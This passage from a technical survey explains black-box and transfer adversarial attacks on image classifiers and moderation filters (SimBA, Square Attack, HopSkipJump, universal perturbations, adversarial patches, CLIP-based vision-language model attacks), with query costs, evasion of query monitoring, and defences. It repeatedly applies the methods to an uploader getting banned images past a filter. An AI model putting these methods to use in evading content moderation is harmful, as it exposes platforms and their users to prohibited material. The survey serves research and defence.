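An attacker can also skip the estimate, try a change, and keep it if the score improves. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call their version SimBA:

1. Choose a colour value at random from those not yet tried.
2. Raise it by a fixed step and query the system. If the score for the correct label falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, lower the original value by the same step and query again. Keep that change if the score falls.
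4. If neither change helps, leave the value alone and go on to another.

The linear filter shows why such a simple procedure works. With the earlier margin and weights and the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, each successful step lowers the total by 0.002, so the attacker needs 1,500 successful steps. Half the first guesses are wrong and require a second query, so the attack averages 1.5 queries per step, or 2,250 in all. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per step on real networks.

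The steps affect different values, so their lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem. After $T$ steps of size $\epsilon$, the change is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ long. In the example this is 7.7, ten times the best length of 0.77. The factor was also ten for an attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions, because 1,500 values are about 1% of the picture. SimBA saves queries by not testing the remaining values.

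Guo and colleagues also tried a version that changes broad waves of brightness instead of single values. A wave affects the whole picture, and networks respond to it more reliably. Either adding or subtracting the change lowered the score for 73% of randomly chosen single values and 98% of randomly chosen waves. On 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single values and 582 with waves, and the median targeted attack took 7,038 and 4,854. Targeted attacks with single values succeeded for every picture, but those with waves failed for about 2.5% even after 60,000 queries, evidently because some pictures need finer changes than waves allow.

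SimBA's steps are small, and it never goes back to correct a poor one. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colours by the maximum allowed. The attacker then picks a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, sets all the values inside it to either the top or the bottom of the permitted range. If the correct label's score drops relative to that of its nearest rival, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another square, using one query per try.

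The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first covers a fifth of a 224 by 224 picture, it is 100 pixels wide. After eight reductions, the squares are 6 pixels wide. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so a bad choice can be corrected. On ImageNet photographs, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous attack with the same kind of budget.

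Random search also has an advantage over attacks with full access to the model. Some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by making the score almost flat around each picture, but do not increase the size of the change needed to cause a wrong label. This is called gradient masking. PGD relies on the gradient, so it fails and the model appears secure. The Square Attack, a random search, is unaffected because it uses no gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it sometimes outperformed white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, so testing only with gradient-based attacks can overstate a model's security.

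### Working from labels alone

If the system returns only a label, most small changes to a picture don't change the answer. To replace the missing score, Ilyas and colleagues added 50 different patterns of faint random noise to a picture and counted how often the system returned the desired label. A picture that keeps the label with more of these patterns is probably further inside the region for that label. The attack then proceeds as before, using this count as the score and starting from a picture that already has the desired label.

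This worked for 90 of 100 pictures, but took a median of 2.7 million queries. Almost all the extra queries come from computing the substitute score, which takes 50 queries each time. The earlier median was 49,624 queries, and 50 times that is about 2.5 million.

The Boundary Attack, published by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge in 2018, doesn't need a score. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts from a picture with the desired wrong label and alternates between steps along the boundary, which keep that label, and steps towards the original picture. The uploader could start with a harmless photograph that the filter passes and gradually turn it into the banned one, backing up whenever the filter blocks the result.

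HopSkipJump, a later attack, uses labels more efficiently. The attacker takes one picture on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they almost meet. The attacker then nudges the picture at random to find which way the boundary faces. On the linear filter, the label is "safe" if a nudge lowers the total and "unsafe" if it raises it. Adding up the "safe" nudges and subtracting the "unsafe" ones gives roughly the shortest direction across the boundary. The attacker uses this direction to move along and past the boundary, then repeats the halving towards the original.

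Labels gathered at the boundary are surprisingly informative. In the linear case, a direction estimated from labels has about 80% of the cosine similarity to the true gradient that the same number of exact scores would give, as long as there are far fewer labels than colour values in the image. An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries mainly to find the boundary and return to it after every move.

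### Which of these attacks compute a gradient

ZOO and the random-pattern attack both estimate the target's gradient and use the estimate in place of the exact gradient, which the attacker never obtains. HopSkipJump estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary without access to scores. The Boundary Attack, SimBA and the Square Attack do not estimate the gradient. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also describes SimBA as working without gradient estimation.

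Attacks that use only the system's answers can still resemble gradient-based attacks. When SimBA raises one colour value and the score falls, the attacker learns the sign of one gradient entry, at least approximately. FGSM also uses only the signs of the gradient entries. On a linear filter, SimBA therefore makes the same changes as FGSM, but to randomly chosen values, one at a time.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Estimates a gradient? | Published queries per picture |
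|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Yes, entry by entry | Up to 384,000, untargeted |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores | Yes, from random patterns | Median 11,550, targeted |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Yes, from random patterns | Median 49,624, targeted |
| SimBA, single values | Scores | No | Median 944 untargeted, 7,038 targeted |
| SimBA, waves | Scores | No | Median 582 untargeted, 4,854 targeted |
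| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Yes, from a substitute score | Median 2.7 million, targeted |

The query counts are only roughly comparable because the studies set different limits on how much an image could be changed. However, Guo and colleagues ran the random-pattern attack alongside SimBA, and SimBA's success rate rose much faster with the number of queries.

In a dispute about real attackers, whether anyone runs these programs matters more than whether the programs estimate a gradient. Every attack in the table sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures to the same system, unlike a person who tries a blur, sees that the filter still blocks the picture, and tries a stronger one.

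### What the attacker is allowed to see

Apruzzese and colleagues divide systems that use machine learning into three groups by what their users can see and do. An open system's source code is public. Users of a closed system can usually submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot inspect the code or the components. Some closed systems allow unlimited free use, while others charge a fee or limit the number of queries. Only the operators can configure and control an invisible system, the kind described earlier. People subject to its decisions may get no response, or one that comes late or also reflects the decisions of other systems.

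All the attacks above need a closed system that answers promptly. The same model may be closed to some people and invisible to others. For example, a commercial moderation service is closed to a platform that pays for its scores, but invisible to the person whose post the platform screens. If that person knows which service the platform uses, they may be able to open an account and query it directly, but they would still have to guess the platform's thresholds and how it prepares the picture.

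Querying the system can be slow even when it is possible. To get one answer from the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's security product, visit their own phishing page, and wait for the company to add it to a blocklist. This might take so long that an attack needing several hundred queries would be pointless.

Coarse answers cause a similar problem. Most of SimBA's small steps would leave SafeSearch's verbal likelihoods unchanged, so the attacker would have to use larger steps or treat each change of wording as a boundary and use a label-only method.

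### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook handles a spammer who posts a pornographic image to make people click on a link. In many research papers, the only obstacle would be a nudity classifier that immediately answers "block" or "allow". At Facebook, the image classifier belongs to the last of four layers, and the spammer has to get past all of them:

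1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts. It can stop an attacker who queries the system repeatedly in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the person obtained the right to post legitimately. It looks for fake or compromised accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. The activity layer examines behaviour, such as how quickly an account acts and how it interacts with other people.
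4. The application layer checks the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other prohibited material.

The order suits spam because very few people buy anything from a single post. A spammer therefore has to post a great deal to earn money, and that volume looks unlike ordinary use. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user carefully may get past the activity layer. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this acceptable because such an attack takes much effort for little return, and the application layer may still catch the post.

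A blocked user usually can't tell which layer acted. The layers also share information, so the activity layer may allow fewer actions to an account that the access layer found suspicious but didn't block. A separate component then chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait. The same picture can therefore get different responses at different times for reasons unrelated to its pixels.

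This would badly mislead an attacker running SimBA. If the platform removed a picture because the account had posted too quickly, the attacker's program would wrongly count the last change to the colours as a mistake. Posting more slowly avoids some of these false signals. But at one upload every ten minutes, day and night, 944 queries would take six and a half days, and the platform would still return no scores.

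Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how many attacks each layer stops, and the description of the system comes from the company that runs it. The description shows that the whole system's answers are a poor guide to the image classifier, but it doesn't show that Facebook's filters are hard to evade.

### Queries that get the attacker noticed

Researchers usually compare these attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr object that queries to a security system do not all have the same consequences for the attacker. A query that the system flags as harmful can lead to a slower connection or a suspended account, whereas one that it passes may have no consequences.

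This is a particular problem for the untargeted attacks with the lowest counts. SimBA starts with a picture that the filter labels "unsafe" and stops as soon as the label changes. If the attacker needs 944 queries, the filter flags the first 943. On a platform that suspends accounts after a few violations, the attacker would go through hundreds of accounts for one picture. A label-only attack that works close to the decision boundary is flagged less often, but the filter still flags about half of the slightly altered images it submits.

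An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Suppose they want to locate the boundary on the line between a harmless picture and a banned one, to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. Repeatedly halving the interval takes ten queries, about five of which would typically be flagged. Moving in tiny steps from the harmless end gets only one query flagged, but it may take more than a thousand queries. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks designed to reduce flagged queries in this way succeeded in doing so, but often needed many more queries overall.

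How much this matters again depends on where the attacker sends the queries. Customers pay a moderation service to detect unsafe pictures, so the service expects to receive them and has no reason to suspend a customer just because a picture is flagged.

Fees are no great obstacle to the more efficient attacks either. Guo and colleagues cite a 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 pictures for Google's service. At that price, 944 queries would cost about $1.40 and 2.7 million label-only queries about $4,000.

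A service can still look for attacks in the pattern of queries. To estimate one gradient entry, ZOO sends two pictures that differ in a single colour value, and even the random-pattern attack sends copies that look the same to a person. Ordinary customers rarely submit hundreds of near-duplicates, so a monitoring system can store a compact fingerprint of each picture and raise an alarm when too many new pictures closely match earlier ones.

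This monitoring makes the attack more laborious, but attackers have found ways around it. They can make successive queries different enough to avoid a match, using any rejections to learn how different they must be. They can also spread the queries over several accounts, although this fails if the service compares fingerprints across accounts. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, cite a 2023 attack that got past several such monitors, but add that a firewall may still react to an unusual burst of requests.

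Monitoring also does little against an attacker who needs few queries. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which the winning malware detector included a layer to counter attackers who query it repeatedly. The detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers hid their malware inside another program and got all 50 samples past it and every other detector.

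### Compression, detectors and human viewers

A picture that fools the model during the attack may still fail when the attacker uses it. Panebianco and colleagues tested three ways this can happen: image compression can destroy the change, an automatic detector can recognise it, or a person can see it. They compared SimBA, its wave version and the Square Attack with their own attack, ECLIPSE.

ECLIPSE measures some gradient entries from the target's scores, as ZOO does, and then blurs the estimate so that each measurement also affects neighbouring pixels. A substitute model helps the attacker choose where to measure by indicating which parts of the picture matter most. The attacker changes the picture using the blurred estimate, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The median attack took 8,125 queries, compared with 9,880 without the substitute and 12,870 without the blur.

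The task was to make a network label photographs of cats as "dog", with 150 altered pictures for each attack. The network ran in the laboratory, so the results do not measure how the attacks perform against a commercial service.

| Attack | Kept its effect after JPEG compression | Detector's ability to tell altered from original (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
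|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA, single values | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA, waves | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

JPEG compression did the most damage because it saves space by storing fine detail less precisely, which often discards the altered details. Panebianco and colleagues report that ECLIPSE had 89% success after compression, but they count any picture whose "dog" score fell by less than 0.3 as a success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that score passes 0.5, so a picture that lost 0.29 could easily be classified as a cat again. Fewer than one in five pictures met the stricter limit in the table, a loss of less than 0.05.

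An attacker can reduce the risk that compression will undo the attack by moving the picture further past the decision boundary, but this takes more queries and a larger change. If the test pictures go through the same compression as the final upload, the system's answers already reflect its effect. The risk is greatest when the attacker develops the picture against a vendor's service and then posts it on a platform that compresses it differently.

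The automatic detector looked for unusual patterns in the pictures' frequencies. It caught 91% of the Square Attack's pictures, whose initial stripes leave an obvious trace, with hardly any false alarms, but it did no better than guessing on ECLIPSE's. This detector was simple and trained on a small set of examples, so a different one might find something it missed.

In the human test, 127 people rated original and altered pictures on a four-point scale. The altered pictures were made with half the budget used in the other two tests, so the pictures from those tests would probably have looked worse. More than half the ratings for SimBA's single-value version and for the Square Attack were "very much visible". The version of SimBA that people noticed least was also the least likely to survive compression, so an attacker who chooses the method with the fewest queries or the least visible changes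 may end up with a picture that doesn't work once compressed.

Which weakness matters depends on the attacker. The uploader's audience does not mind visible noise, but a human moderator might recognise the noise as an attempt to evade the filter.

The evidence from deployed services is older. Ilyas and colleagues' picture of the skiers dates from 2018, and Guo and colleagues demonstrated SimBA on Google Cloud Vision in 2019. Both teams had access to scores and didn't have to evade a platform's other checks. We can't infer from their success how often an attacker could do the same against a current service that monitors its queries.

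### The 2021 phishing contest

A 2021 contest gave entrants nearly ideal conditions for a query attack. The organisers gave them the HTML of ten phishing pages and asked them to alter it without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors returned a probability of phishing for each page submitted, and a page evaded a detector if that probability was below 0.1. Entrants could make as many attempts as they liked, but the organisers broke ties by the number of queries.

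Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners used 320 queries, the next two teams used 343 and 608, and the fourth used 9,982, about 31 times as many as the winners. Checking every page against every detector once takes 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full rounds of checks.

However, Apruzzese and colleagues found from the organisers' records that the contestant with 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase in time, but counting both winners for the full 42 days gives 84 person-days against 12, a factor of seven.

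Even this figure reflects elapsed time more than work done. The winners made their first submission on day 31, and there is no record of what they did before then. If they started that day, they spent about 22 person-days, less than twice as many as the solo contestant. They had also taken a wait-and-see approach. They could see on a public leaderboard how many queries they had to beat, and the second-placed team had finished with 343 only a day before they did.

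The winners said that they first considered copying the detectors by collecting many answers and training substitutes, but gave up the idea because the leader in the ranking had used so few queries. Instead, they used their detailed knowledge of HTML to make changes likely to work on the first attempt. The fourth team's 9,982 queries apparently came from an automated process that needed little human attention.

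At Google's 2019 price for image queries, making 320 queries instead of 9,982 would save about $14.50. That saving would not justify even one extra hour of an expert's time, unless the additional queries risked exposing the attacker. A query count leaves out both the expert's time and that risk, so the attack with fewer queries can be the worse choice for the attacker.

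## Perturbations computed in advance and reused

Every attack described so far starts over with each image. An attacker can also compute a perturbation once and apply it to as many images as they like.

On the linear filter, an attacker loses nothing by computing a perturbation in advance and reusing it. The gradient for an unsafe picture has the entries $-(1-p)\,w_i$. Only $p$ depends on the picture, and it doesn't affect the signs, so FGSM makes the same change to every unsafe picture. With the earlier numbers, this change lowers each total by 5.9, which gets every unsafe picture with a margin below 5.9 past the filter. In a deep network, the signs differ from picture to picture, so it is not obvious that one change could work for many.

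### One pattern for many pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that it often can. They looked for a single pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\left[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\right] \ge 1-\eta$$

The first keeps the change to every colour value within the budget. The second requires the pattern to change the label of nearly all pictures, where $\eta$ is the share on which it may fail. The algorithm builds the pattern up gradually:

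1. Start with an empty pattern, $v = 0$.
2. Add $v$ to the next picture in a training set. If the label changes, go on to the following picture.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that would push this picture across the boundary, and add that change to $v$.
4. Pull $v$ back inside the budget.
5. Go through the set again until $v$ fools the required share of it.

The third step uses the model's gradient. Applying the finished pattern to a new picture takes one addition per colour value and no gradient.

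Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. On 50,000 other photographs, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels the networks had originally given. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 possible labels, still changed over 30% of the labels on the network GoogLeNet.

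Universal patterns probably work because the decision boundaries around different pictures face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest change that takes each photograph to the boundary, and found that a small set of shared directions accounted for most of these changes. If the changes had pointed in unrelated directions, the best universal pattern would have needed to be about as long as random noise. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of labels, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise of the same length and 85% for the universal pattern. The earlier argument about partial information helps to explain why the mixture did better than noise, since its cosine with any one of the 100 directions is about 1/10, ignoring sign, compared with 1/388 for entirely random noise.

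The patterns also transfer to other networks. The one made on VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the other five networks, and the one made on GoogLeNet changed 39.2% to 46.2%. These rates compare surprisingly well with those for changes made separately for each picture. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the ten-step attack on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, with a budget of 16. A universal pattern from the larger ResNet-152 changed 47.0% of VGG-16's labels with a budget of 10. The two studies count successes differently, so the gap means little, but a pattern that has to work on thousands of photographs probably overfits less than one made for a single photograph.

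### Patterns from a formula

Universal patterns often look like the wavy textures that graphics software generates for film and games. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tested whether such textures would fool a classifier without any optimisation.

Their most effective texture was Perlin noise. The program places a random arrow at each point of a grid, measures how far each pixel lies along the four nearest arrows, and blends the results smoothly into a value $p(i,j)$ for the pixel at position $(i,j)$. Graphics programmers call these arrows gradients, but they have nothing to do with a model. The program then adds up several layers of noise, each twice as fine as the last, and passes the sum through a sine wave to turn it into sharp bands:

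$$G(i,j) = \sin\left(2\pi\phi \sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\left(\frac{2^{n-1}\, i}{\lambda_1}, \frac{2^{n-1}\, j}{\lambda_2}\right)\right)$$

An attacker chooses only four numbers: the two wavelengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the number of layers $\Omega$, and $\phi$, which sets how close together the bands are.

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 such patterns at random and added each to 5,000 photographs with a budget of 16. Inception-v3 mislabelled 57.7% of the photographs with the median pattern, 73.2% with the best one, and 27.0% with random noise. It mislabelled 22.3% with nothing added. Even if all of those stayed wrong, the median pattern fooled the network on 46% of the photographs it had labelled correctly, the best pattern on 66%, and random noise on 6%.

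One pattern often worked on several networks. The best pattern for Inception-v3 raised the error rate of VGG-19 from 29.4% to 86.7% and that of ResNet-50 from 25.9% to 77.4%. It also raised the error rate of a network trained to resist gradient attacks, from 20.1% to 45.9%.

An attacker who can query the target can choose the four numbers better. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of past trials to decide what to try next. Their attack never calculates or estimates a gradient of the target model. Using only the labels of 50 photographs, it found a pattern that led to a 71.4% error rate on the 5,000 others. The search took at most 100 trials, or 5,000 queries. The attacker could then reuse the pattern without querying the target again.

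### Printed patches

A pattern can also cover a small area and change it completely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a round sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster. They pasted the patch $q$ into training photographs $x$ at random places $l$, with random rotations and sizes $t$, and used gradients to maximise the average log-probability of the wrong label $\hat y$:

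$$\hat q = \arg\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid \mathrm{paste}(q, x, t, l))\right]$$

Averaging over many scenes makes the patch work wherever someone puts it. VGG-16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues laid the printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. They had made the patch using five networks, including VGG-16. On a phone app whose model they had not used, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

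Brown and colleagues think that patches work because a classifier must choose one label for a scene with several objects. It picks the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real one. If so, a toaster patch may be of little use to the uploader, because several moderation services score each category of harm separately. A picture can look very much like a toaster and still score highly for nudity. The uploader would need a patch optimised to lower the nudity score.

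### Vision-language models

Newer systems often describe a picture or answer questions about it instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Many of these vision-language models process the picture with the image network from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Because these models share the image network, a pattern that causes errors in CLIP might work on all of them.

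Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, optimised a pattern to make each altered picture's embedding as different as possible from the original's. They used up to 64 versions of CLIP as substitutes for the target model. At each step they calculated gradients on only some of these, favouring those the pattern fooled least. The pattern could change each colour value by at most 12 levels out of 255.

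Success here means the relative loss of performance, so a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% success. On nine versions of CLIP that were not among the substitutes, a pattern made on a single substitute averaged 48.4% success over eight sets of pictures. Choosing from 16 substitutes raised the average to 69.2%, and choosing from 64 raised it to 75.6%. With 64 substitutes, success ranged from 57.1% to 97.8% depending on the set of pictures.

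They then added the same pattern to pictures for four open vision-language models:

| Model | Loss of performance on captions and questions |
|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 53–67% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 28–53% |
| LLaVA-7B | 25–40% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4–29% |

In a typical failure, a model described a river landscape as a book cover. Huang and colleagues also made targeted patterns. One, meant to suggest a great white shark flying over a bridge, led LLaVA to describe a shark flying over a city. All four models date from 2023, so we can't infer from these results how well such a pattern would work on the commercial systems of 2026.

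*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its attack, which alters both picture and text, has limited transfer in some situations, particularly with small budgets. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that universal patterns transferred less well to new sets of pictures than to new models. Huang and colleagues found little sign of this. When they made their pattern from different photographs, its average fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. Optimising against many substitutes may have made the pattern less dependent on a particular set of pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that nobody had yet evaluated universal attacks on cars that use vision-language models.

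### The edge filter

A universal pattern makes the same change to every picture, while a filter applies one rule whose effect depends on the picture. Warnecke and Rieck tested one filter that needs no model and another that they optimised on a model.

The first is the Sobel filter, the textbook edge detector mentioned earlier. It slides two three-by-three grids of numbers over a grey version of the picture. At each position, it multiplies the nine pixels by the nine numbers in each grid and adds up the results, an operation called convolution. The first grid, $K_x$, has 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row, so it responds to differences between the rows above and below. The second grid, $K_y$, has the same numbers in columns from left to right, so it responds to differences between left and right. The edge strength $S(x)$ is the square root of the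 sum of the two squared results, which is zero in a patch of uniform colour. If the pixels to the left of a position have brightness 200 and those to the right 100, $K_y$ gives 400 and $K_x$ gives 0, so the strength is 400.

The attack adds $\mu S(x)$ to each colour channel. If $\mu$ is −0.1, it darkens the pixels at this edge by 40 levels and leaves flat areas unchanged. Warnecke and Rieck found that darkening edges worked slightly better than brightening them. They tested VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet V2, a newer collection that shares no pictures with the networks' training data. The success rate is the share of pictures whose label changed.

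They compared the edge filter with plain noise of the same overall strength. The noise did better on VGG, equally well on ResNet and slightly worse on Inception. They advise caution because noise alters every pixel, whereas the edge filter alters only a small part of the picture. The noise in this test also only darkened pixels. At an overall strength of 25 levels, it darkens the picture by about 20 levels on average, so the comparison partly measures how the networks react to a darker picture.

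Even so, the result counts against the idea that edges can replace gradients. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that adding edges resembles one step of FGSM if the edge map is close to the gradient. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which determine whether it brightens or darkens each pixel. Edge strength is never negative, so an edge map can't supply those signs, though it may show which pixels matter.

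### The optimised filter

The second filter also has three by three numbers, one set for each colour channel, or 27 in all. Warnecke and Rieck adjusted these numbers, $k$, with gradients from the target network to minimise

$$-\sum_{x} \ell\left(x + x * k,\; f(x),\; \theta\right) + \lambda\|k\|_2^2$$

where $x * k$ is the convolution of the picture with the filter. The first term rewards a high loss on the network's original label, and the second penalises large filter values. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives a weaker filter. They trained with many values of $\lambda$ and chose filters of comparable strength.

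With only 100 training pictures, the optimised filter changed 56% of VGG's labels, compared with 27% for the edge filter. With 1,000 training pictures, the rate roughly doubled on ResNet and tripled on Inception. Plain noise beat the edge filter on VGG, so the advantage of optimisation over noise on that network must be smaller than the gap between 56% and 27%.

One of the optimised filters for ResNet, scaled so that its largest entry is 1 in size, has −1 at the centre, about 0.80 directly above, below, left and right of the centre, and about −0.53 at the four corners. The nine numbers add up to only about 0.1, so the filter hardly changes an area of uniform colour. It responds most to fine textures that alternate like a chessboard. A five-by-five filter, set for the smaller of the two changes tested, made ResNet answer "window screen" in 39.1% of successful attacks. The most effective pattern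 from Co and colleagues' second formula, Gabor noise, also made Inception-v3 answer "window screen" more often than any other label. Both attacks may therefore work partly by adding a fine mesh that the networks associate with window screens.

The filters also worked on networks for which they were not made. Warnecke and Rieck give each result as a percentage of the success rate that the target's own filter achieved:

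| Filter made on | Used against | Stronger change (20 dB) | Weaker change (30 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet | 102% | 98% |
| VGG | Inception | 96% | 102% |
| ResNet | VGG | 93% | 50% |
| ResNet | Inception | 82% | 51% |
| Inception | VGG | 86% | 91% |
| Inception | ResNet | 69% | 75% |

A figure of 96% here does not mean that the filter made the classifier mislabel 96% of the pictures. The VGG filter did 2% better on ResNet than ResNet's own filter, but it was also slightly stronger.

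The absolute rates are less clear. For three by three filters, the abstract gives a range of 30% to 80%, the introduction gives 45% to 94%, and the conclusion mentions perturbations with more than 90% success. Warnecke and Rieck also write that the Inception filter fooled ResNet almost three times as often as it fooled Inception. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the filter can't have fooled Inception much more than a third of the time. That fits the low end of the abstract's range but falls below the introduction's. The text also still has "X" and "Y" in place of two results, so the headline figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

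### How visible is 20 decibels?

The "dB" in the table stands for decibels, the unit of the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which measures how much two pictures differ. A lower PSNR means a larger change. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change to a colour value, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

At 20 dB, $r$ is 25.5 levels out of 255, and at 30 dB it is about 8. A universal pattern with a budget of 10 has a PSNR of at least 28 dB, and one with a budget of 16 has a PSNR of at least 24 dB. Therefore, the filters at 20 dB change the picture considerably more than those patterns can.

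Averaging over the whole picture also hides the largest changes. If a filter altered a quarter of the colour values equally and left the rest alone, each altered value would have to change by 51 levels to reach 20 dB. In their introduction, Warnecke and Rieck describe the changes above 20 dB as hardly noticeable, but they later report that those at 20 dB are more visible and include small blurred spots. They judged the pictures by eye and did not test them on other people.

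At 30 dB, where the changes are described as imperceptible, the ResNet filter was only about half as effective on the other two networks as those networks' own filters. The stronger version of this filter transfers better but is easier for a human moderator to notice.

### Makers and users

Brown and colleagues pointed out that one attacker could make a patch and distribute it online for others to print and use. They included a printable patch in their paper and invited readers to try it. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) supplies ready-made patches for testing classifiers. Huang and colleagues have published a library of universal patterns that a programmer can apply in three lines of code. The fastest version of their method took 0.3 days of computing on a graphics processor. Image-cloaking tools divide the work between developers and artists in a similar way.

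As with the stranger's published filter in the first section, people can use a precomputed perturbation without computing any gradients themselves, even if its maker did. One skilled maker could matter more to a platform than a hundred users. Showing that an attack involved no gradient of any model therefore requires evidence about where the tool came from, as well as about the person who used it.

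None of these experiments shows that criminals trade such patterns. Reused patterns would be easier to detect than gradient attacks made separately for each picture, because investigators could average suspicious uploads pixel by pixel. If colour values vary by about 60 levels between pictures, averaging 100 unrelated pictures reduces that variation to about 6 levels but leaves a shared pattern of 10 levels at full strength. The test would miss patterns that users had moved or resized differently in each picture. A shared pattern might also be procedural noise, so finding one would not prove that its maker used gradients.

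### When the defender knows the pattern

A defender who has a copy of the pattern can check each upload for it by multiplying every colour value by the pattern's value at the same place and adding up the results. Suppose the pattern moves each value up or down by 10 levels and the picture's own values vary by 60. With 150,528 values, the pattern adds about 15 million to the total, while the picture would typically contribute only about 230,000 if its values were unrelated to the pattern and to each other. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are often alike, so the test would be less clear in practice, but the large number of pixels helps both the defender and the attacker.

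A user can try to avoid the test by shifting or resizing the pattern, but the defender can search for shifted and resized copies. The maker can also issue a new pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five patterns for GoogLeNet by reordering the training images, and the cosine similarity between any two was no more than 0.1. A detector for one pattern would therefore pick up at most a tenth of its usual signal from another.

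Retraining the classifier on known patterns doesn't remove the weakness either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on pictures altered with ten different patterns. A new pattern made for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%. However, the researchers had the retrained network's weights when they made the new patterns. Retraining might protect better against people who have only an old pattern, but the experiment did not measure this.

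How well a defence works also depends on the kind of change. Huang and colleagues tried their attacks on two versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. The universal pattern had success rates of only 13.4% and 6.6% on these, but a universal patch still succeeded about 96% of the time on both. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a certified defence against patches that works with any image classifier. A certificate for a picture guarantees that no patch within stated limits can change its label.

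A defender has no single pattern to search for when the attacker uses an optimised filter or procedural noise. A defender who obtains the filter can still apply it to many pictures and train a detector on the results. With procedural noise, both sides have the formula, and an attacker can change the pattern by putting four new numbers into it.

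## Ordinary image edits that use no model at all

Blurring and colour inversion come with ordinary photo-editing software, and people used them long before neural networks classified pictures. Universal patterns and optimised filters, by contrast, exist only because someone set out to fool a classifier. In Warnecke and Rieck's notation, blurring and inversion are $A(x)$ because the picture is the only input. They matter in practice because investigators have found similar edits in real phishing pages and pornographic posts, as the next section describes.

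### Why an edit can confuse a network but not a person

Alecci and colleagues used seven edits in their 2026 audit. Two blur the picture, two add noise and three change its colours.

Box blur replaces each pixel with the plain average of a square of pixels around it. Gaussian blur also takes an average, but gives more weight to the nearest pixels. Both remove fine detail and keep large shapes. People can recognise a body from its outline, but a network may depend on the fine texture that the blur removes.

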